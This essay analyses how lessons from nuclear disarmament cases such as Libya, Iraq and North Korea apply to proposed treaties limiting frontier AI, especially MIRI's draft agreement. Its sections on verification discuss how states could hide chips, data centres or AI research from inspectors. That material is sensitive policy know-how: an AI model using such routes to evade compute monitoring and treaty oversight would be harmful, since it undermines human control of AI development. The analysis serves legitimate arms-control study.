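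AI model weights are easier to smuggle than nuclear equipment. Khan had to ship centrifuges to Libya, which allowed the British and Americans to divert the ship. A thief could send weights over a network or carry them out on a drive, and the owner might never notice. A government that relied on a secret model for its defence therefore could not be sure that the model was still secret. Such theft makes it easier for a weaker state to obtain frontier AI and harder for any state to keep a lead. An enemy could also study a stolen copy at leisure and look for ways to fool the model.

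### The danger of being close to success

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a bid for AI dominance would invite sabotage. If one state seemed about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the system, endangering everyone, or keep control and use the system against them. They could secretly disrupt the model's training, launch cyber attacks or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Knowing this, each side would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. If they are right, a state making such a bid would risk being attacked before it succeeded, as a state with an unfinished nuclear programme does.

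The analogy is good, but it fits some states much better than others. The United States and China lead in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. Those weapons protect them while they develop AI, as the artillery facing Seoul protected North Korea. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would risk a nuclear war, so covert sabotage seems much more likely. A country without a nuclear arsenal or a powerful protector would be in much greater danger if it tried to do the same. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres are only partial evidence for the theory. They showed that drones can disable such sites, but Iran said it struck them because they might be supporting the enemy's war effort, and it did not claim to be stopping the development of a dangerous model.

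It would also be hard to tell when an AI project had become dangerous. With uranium, inspectors can measure the level of enrichment and estimate the remaining work. Rivals can count an AI project's chips and watch its power lines, but its lead may come from a better method, which satellites can't detect. In Debs and Monteiro's model of the Iraq war, poor information makes mistaken attacks more likely. Rivals could destroy a government's data centres because they wrongly believed it had made a breakthrough, much as Saddam was overthrown over weapons he no longer had.

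### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

A nuclear deterrent depends on second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after an enemy attacks first. If AI could take that ability away, it would be decisive even against governments that have followed North Korea's advice not to give up nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could make the ocean "transparent", exposing submarines. AI might find every mobile launcher on land, produce deceptions so elaborate that a government could not tell whether it was under attack, or lead to missile defences good enough to stop any remaining warheads. A superintelligent system would also speed up all other military research, so the decisive weapon could be one that nobody has thought of. They suggest that a state with sole control of such a system might be as overwhelming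 as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib describe a scenario from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner in which AI finds an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones disable them. The first country to do this would quickly become the only one with a nuclear arsenal, and could then demand tribute or annex what it liked. A country with this ability might feel pressed to use it before a rival developed equally good AI.

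The reliability such an attack needs depends on the number of warheads. Suppose the attacker destroys each warhead with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that none of n warheads survives is then qⁿ. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads now, and South Korean analysts expect it to have 400 by 2040.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Chance that none of 60 survives | Chance that none of 400 survives |
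| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 55% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 67% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead in a stock of 60 would still run a 45 per cent risk of leaving at least one. Missile defence would lower the risk of losing a city. But if it stopped nine in ten of the surviving warheads, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each warhead on the ground would still run about a 26 per cent risk of a nuclear reply, which would be enough to deter most governments.

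The calculation probably overstates the defender's chances because it treats each warhead separately. A single success, such as breaking into the system that carries launch orders, might stop the whole arsenal. The case that AI could be decisive is strongest if such a shared weakness exists.

Goldstein and Salib are unsure that advanced AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Nuclear weapons are a primitive technology, they point out, and the first ones contained no computers. Missiles need guidance systems, but engineers of the 1950s would have understood them. The warheads are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. Submarines can stay hundreds of feet down in an enormous ocean, and AI can't change the physics that limits how far useful sound travels through churning seawater. They accept that launch orders might be a weak point, but warn against assuming that a sufficiently advanced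 AI can do anything.

Goldstein and Salib expect a threatened government to respond by hardening its arsenal. It might let more people launch the weapons, in case drones killed the president. It might build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone regularly tells it not to. A weaker state might even threaten to blow up its stockpile in place, if it had enough warheads to wreck the climate. Missile defence would be irrelevant to such a threat. Each of these measures would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

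Their argument works best for the United States and Russia. North Korea has nothing like the American submarine fleet, and its launchers must hide in a fairly small country, so AI could put its arsenal at risk long before it threatened a superpower's. This gives Kim Jong Un another reason to want hundreds of warheads, although he hasn't said so publicly. Some of the defences would also be harder for him to adopt than for an American president. Letting his generals launch nuclear weapons, for example, would require him to trust every one of them. Automatic retaliation may suit him better, and a 2022 North Korean law already calls for an immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the nuclear forces.

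Under either position in this debate, a nuclear-armed ruler has no reason to give up his warheads in exchange for AI. If submarines and dispersed warheads will continue to deter attack, he should keep them. If AI may soon be able to find them, he should build more, hide them better, and perhaps acquire AI as well.

Governments without nuclear weapons have more to fear from AI. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear powers don't normally threaten nuclear war over other countries' territory, which is why American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine. An AI superpower could therefore fight wars in countries without nuclear weapons, with much better conventional forces and little fear of a nuclear reply. The ruler of such a country could try to build rival AI, but others might refuse to sell him the chips. He could also try to build a nuclear bomb. North Korea built one under heavy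 sanctions, using technology that was already decades old.

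## What the lesson implies for agreements to limit AI

No government has yet given up frontier AI under pressure, so the lesson can only be applied to proposals. One of the most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's fifteen articles and a commentary on each. In a July 2026 version with the same title, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett say that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

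### What a state would give up and keep

The draft limits AI mainly by limiting computing power. It measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model still near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could do smaller runs without permission.

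Each state would also have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a monitored facility. States would restrict research into better training methods, better AI chips, and ways of spreading training across many sites. The halt could last for decades.

States would keep quite a lot. They could go on running existing models and developing AI for particular uses, such as medicine or self-driving cars. Companies would still own their chips, though some would have to move them.

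The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. At first they would be its only members, and each would have a veto. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any state, inside or outside the agreement, seemed to be building superintelligence, others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The draft calls these attacks "Protective Actions". It also presumes that unauthorised training above the limit is aimed at superintelligence, even if a country were only repeating what DeepSeek had done.

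| Term in the draft | What a leader who believes the lesson would fear | Closest case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on large training runs | Giving up a capability before knowing its worth | Libya's centrifuges |
| Register of chips | Giving enemies a list of targets | Iraq's declarations |
| American and Chinese approval of medium-sized runs | A rival withholding permission for unrelated reasons | The American veto over lifting sanctions on Iraq |
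| Remote switch-off of chips | Losing AI in a crisis | Ukraine's warheads, with launch codes in Moscow |
| Restrictions on research | Losing the skill to start again | South Africa's destroyed bomb designs |
| Inspections at short notice | Spying | Inspectors' requests to enter Saddam's palaces |
| Force against violators | A limited attack that becomes regime change | Libya in 2011 |
| Surrender of chips on leaving | Having no way out if others cheat | Libya's equipment in Tennessee |

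Under the draft, states may not use Protective Actions as a pretext for regime change, and must stop once the threat is gone. But the Security Council also gave the coalition in Libya a limited purpose, and within a month the coalition's leaders had made Gaddafi's departure a condition for ending the bombing. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are not reassuring either. One is the bombing of Iraq in December 1998, when Saddam had no hidden weapons left. Another is the bombing of Iran in June 2025, which was followed eight months later by the war that killed Iran's supreme leader. The Executive Council would review each attack, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

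### Proving that there is no hidden project

The draft deals well with Saddam's worst mistake, which was to destroy weapons in secret. It would bar states from destroying chips without oversight and have inspectors certify each destruction. Chips should also be easier to count than Iraq's bombs were, because a handful of companies design and make most of them and keep sales records. Knowledge of sales helped Libya prove its nuclear disarmament, because British and American spies knew what Khan had sold it.

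But the records have large gaps. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so even the Chinese government may not know where all of its chips are. They expect inspectors to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but are unsure about those with 1,000. MIRI guesses in a post about covert projects that the count would miss chips equivalent to 10,000 to 500,000 H100s. By the draft's arithmetic, 10,000 H100s working together could finish a forbidden training run in a little over a day. Most of the missing chips would probably be scattered or broken, but no state could prove it. Even after occupying Iraq, American forces could not account for as many as 25 of its biological bombs.

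A government that wanted to cheat could hide a data centre in several ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that inspectors would struggle to find an underwater data centre, or training spread over many small clusters. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, so a state might be able to power them covertly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that it is less clear whether anyone could train a frontier model under the sea.

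Research is even easier to hide than chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, and calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". He also expects AI systems to be doing much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. That would make inspection harder, because inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists but can't easily find every copy of a program. The draft treaty lets states keep running existing models partly because those of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. Under a treaty signed later, inspectors would have to check what states were using their models for, which would be more intrusive.

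MIRI's answer to this uncertainty is what its post calls "verification at gunpoint". World leaders who feared extinction would tell a suspected state to convince them that it had no dangerous project, or lose the infrastructure. Iraq faced much the same demand in 2002 and could not meet it. A state with no dangerous project could also fail because some of its chips had gone missing.

Late admissions would also be risky for states, as Iraq found whenever a new admission proved an old declaration false. The draft requires states to update their registers every 90 days but does not guarantee that a late declaration will go unpunished. An initial amnesty period would be an easy improvement.

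### Rebuilding after a broken promise

Under the draft, most large data centres would stay where they are, unlike the Libyan centrifuges that went to Tennessee. A state that expelled the inspectors could return to forbidden training almost at once, because 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours to reach the limit. It could therefore respond to a broken promise, as Iran did when it went back to enriching more uranium after the United States left the 2015 deal.

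Other terms take away much of this protection. The treaty's technical body could require switches that let the Executive Council turn chips off remotely if it could not verify compliance. Such a switch resembles the button Putin worries about, and Russia would not start with a seat on the council. The council could also cap production of new chips. Existing chips usually last only a few years, and most countries cannot make replacements, with or without a treaty.

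The withdrawal clause is harsher still. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, export or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. Others could still attack it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say the clause goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. They have an understandable reason, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. But the clause makes no exception for a state that leaves because others are cheating. Even that state would have to disarm completely first, which is roughly what North Korea means by the Libya model.

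A compromise might let members suspend their own limits in proportion to another member's proven violation. Delay in proving the violation would matter a great deal, because a state still keeping to its limits could fall behind quickly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

### What inspectors would learn

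The register would list the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster, and how they are connected. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering chips together has a military use, because it makes them "easier to surveil and disable if necessary".

The register would reveal little new about the biggest sites, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. It would reveal much more about small and military data centres. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites, but that may not be enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes openness about military AI as a seemingly insurmountable hurdle at present.

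A different version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That version would have inspectors monitor the whereabouts of people who used to work on restricted research, and those records would give an attacker a list of people as well as buildings.

Engineers may eventually reduce the problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding tamper-proof devices to AI chips to check that the owner is following the rules without revealing anything else. Scher and colleagues think that chips secure enough for this are probably two to five years away. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a state could use such devices to show that its AI threatens nobody, and so remove any reason to attack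 it in self-defence. That would help against an enemy whose real worry was AI, but similar proof about his weapons would not have helped Saddam if Butt is right that Washington wanted a war to restore its reputation.

Keeping inspectors out is also risky, since uncertainty about Iran's uranium may have made the second attack on it more likely. The attackers who killed Khamenei relied on knowing his location, which an inspector counting chips would not have known.

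### Limits on the strongest states

In all the cases from Iraq to Syria, the main powers demanding disarmament kept their own nuclear arsenals. The draft's training limits would also bind the United States and China, which would give up the most because they lead in AI. Libya, by contrast, became weaker against countries that kept their weapons. A ruler with no prospect of building frontier AI would give up little by joining, and in return the strongest states would stop pulling further ahead. Someone who took the disarmament lesson seriously might well welcome those terms.

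The same ruler would notice that much inequality remained, because the United States and China would still have their armies and far more chips for running existing models. Gaddafi would have been no safer in 2011 if NATO's members had agreed to stop improving their AI.

The two powers would also control the inspections. Both would have to agree to a challenge inspection, in which a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours, so either could block inspections of itself and its allies. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a similar right to request challenge inspections, but Scher notes that nobody has ever used it. In 2024, Ali Khamenei warned of an AI version of the IAEA whose permission Iran would need. A year later, Scher (2025) called the planned body the IAIA, after the IAEA, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an early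 draft.

The version on the book's website is more equal. Its council has fifteen members, including Russia, Britain and France, and approves inspections by majority vote. Smaller states would probably prefer this, but Washington and Beijing might refuse to join a body whose other members could outvote them.

The use of force is the hardest part of an agreement to apply equally. Because the United States and China have nuclear weapons, states would in practice use Protective Actions mainly against countries without them. A leader who feared such an attack would have one more reason to want nuclear weapons.

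### Whether stopping costs anything

MIRI's researchers think comparisons with disarmament miss the main point. Scher said in his talk that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner along with everyone else. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, argues that a government that understood this would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty. It points out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders do not want to die.

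If the danger is as great as they believe, the argument is sound. A leader who is sure a machine would kill him gives up nothing by not building it. The North Korean example is less helpful, because the Kims built the bomb thinking that they could control it and that it would keep them alive.

However, leaders may judge the odds differently. The book's website concedes that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Neither Putin nor Xi has publicly described AI as suicidal, and both have called it a source of growth.

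A ruler's fear of being overthrown makes this worse. Suppose, using invented figures, a ruler cares only about his own survival and sees a 10 per cent chance of being overthrown and killed if everyone stops. He also believes that a superintelligence would make him completely safe if it did not kill him. He would then do better to build it unless he thought it had more than a 10 per cent chance of killing him. If Gaddafi's death has persuaded him that the danger of overthrow is 30 per cent, he would accept a risk of up to 30 per cent from the superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and most people would agree, but it would not stop this ruler. The example leaves out the risk that others would catch him and destroy his data centres, and MIRI puts so much weight on enforcement because that risk could deter him.

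Even a leader who shares MIRI's fears would lose something by agreeing to limit AI. Nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, so the draft sets its limit well below the level its authors think is dangerous. States would therefore give up better medicines and better drones as well as the superintelligence that might kill them. The draft acknowledges that it sacrifices useful AI.

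If leaders remain unconvinced, MIRI would resort to pressure. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI staff call North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how to deal with governments that pursue dangerous technology. The choice is odd, because North Korea now has dozens of warheads and Iran still holds its enriched uranium. A leader who believed the disarmament lesson would conclude from them that it is better to hold out and finish the technology quickly. More pressure would also make it harder to convince him that he would be safe after giving in, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma.

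### Terms that the cases support

The best-supported rule is that penalties should depend on conduct and end when a state complies. South Africa and Libya both saw sanctions lifted after they met demands, while Iraq's officials stopped expecting relief and eventually stopped cooperating. The draft only partly follows this rule, because it specifies when Protective Actions must stop but is less clear about when sanctions must. It also lets either council member veto the technical body's decisions, so one of them could perhaps block a finding that a state had complied, as the United States could with Iraq. Pauly's remedy of sanctions that expire unless renewed would be safer if both powers had to agree to renewal. However, this evidence comes from only three cases, and lifting sanctions did not save Gaddafi later.

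The evidence for moving in stages is more mixed. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then share information, and later accept binding limits. Libya's settlement advanced through a series of steps and rewards, but North Korea's step-by-step deals all collapsed. Delay also carries a particular risk with AI. Scher warned in his talk that a government expecting inspectors in a year might use the time to build a secret data centre. It would probably be better to build trust slowly but count the chips quickly once a treaty is signed, starting with the largest sites.

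Letting states keep civilian uses of a restricted technology makes a deal easier to accept and gives them something to lose. Iran kept its enrichment plants under the 2015 deal and honoured the deal for as long as the United States did, but the plants later gave its enemies a reason to bomb it. Data centres would carry the same danger if a state could switch them back to forbidden training within hours.

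None of these cases involved limits that applied equally to all parties. The closest precedents are the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear forces, and Scher and colleagues borrow many of their inspection rules from those treaties. But each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither had to rely on the treaty for its survival. Most members of an AI agreement would not have that protection.

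All of this evidence comes from a few government-owned weapons programmes, whereas private companies build most AI and nearly every industry can use it. The evidence suggests which terms would frighten a government, but it isn't enough to predict which terms would persuade a government to sign an agreement.

The draft also lacks a security guarantee, which Libya asked for in 2003 and never got from the United States. Scher and colleagues mention security as a benefit that might attract members, but none of the fifteen articles contains a promise to protect a state that complies or to leave its government alone. Such a promise would be worth making, although Gaddafi's experience suggests that a leader should not rely on it for survival. A state that keeps chips it can restart has less need to trust the promise, but other countries would have only hours to react if that state cheated.
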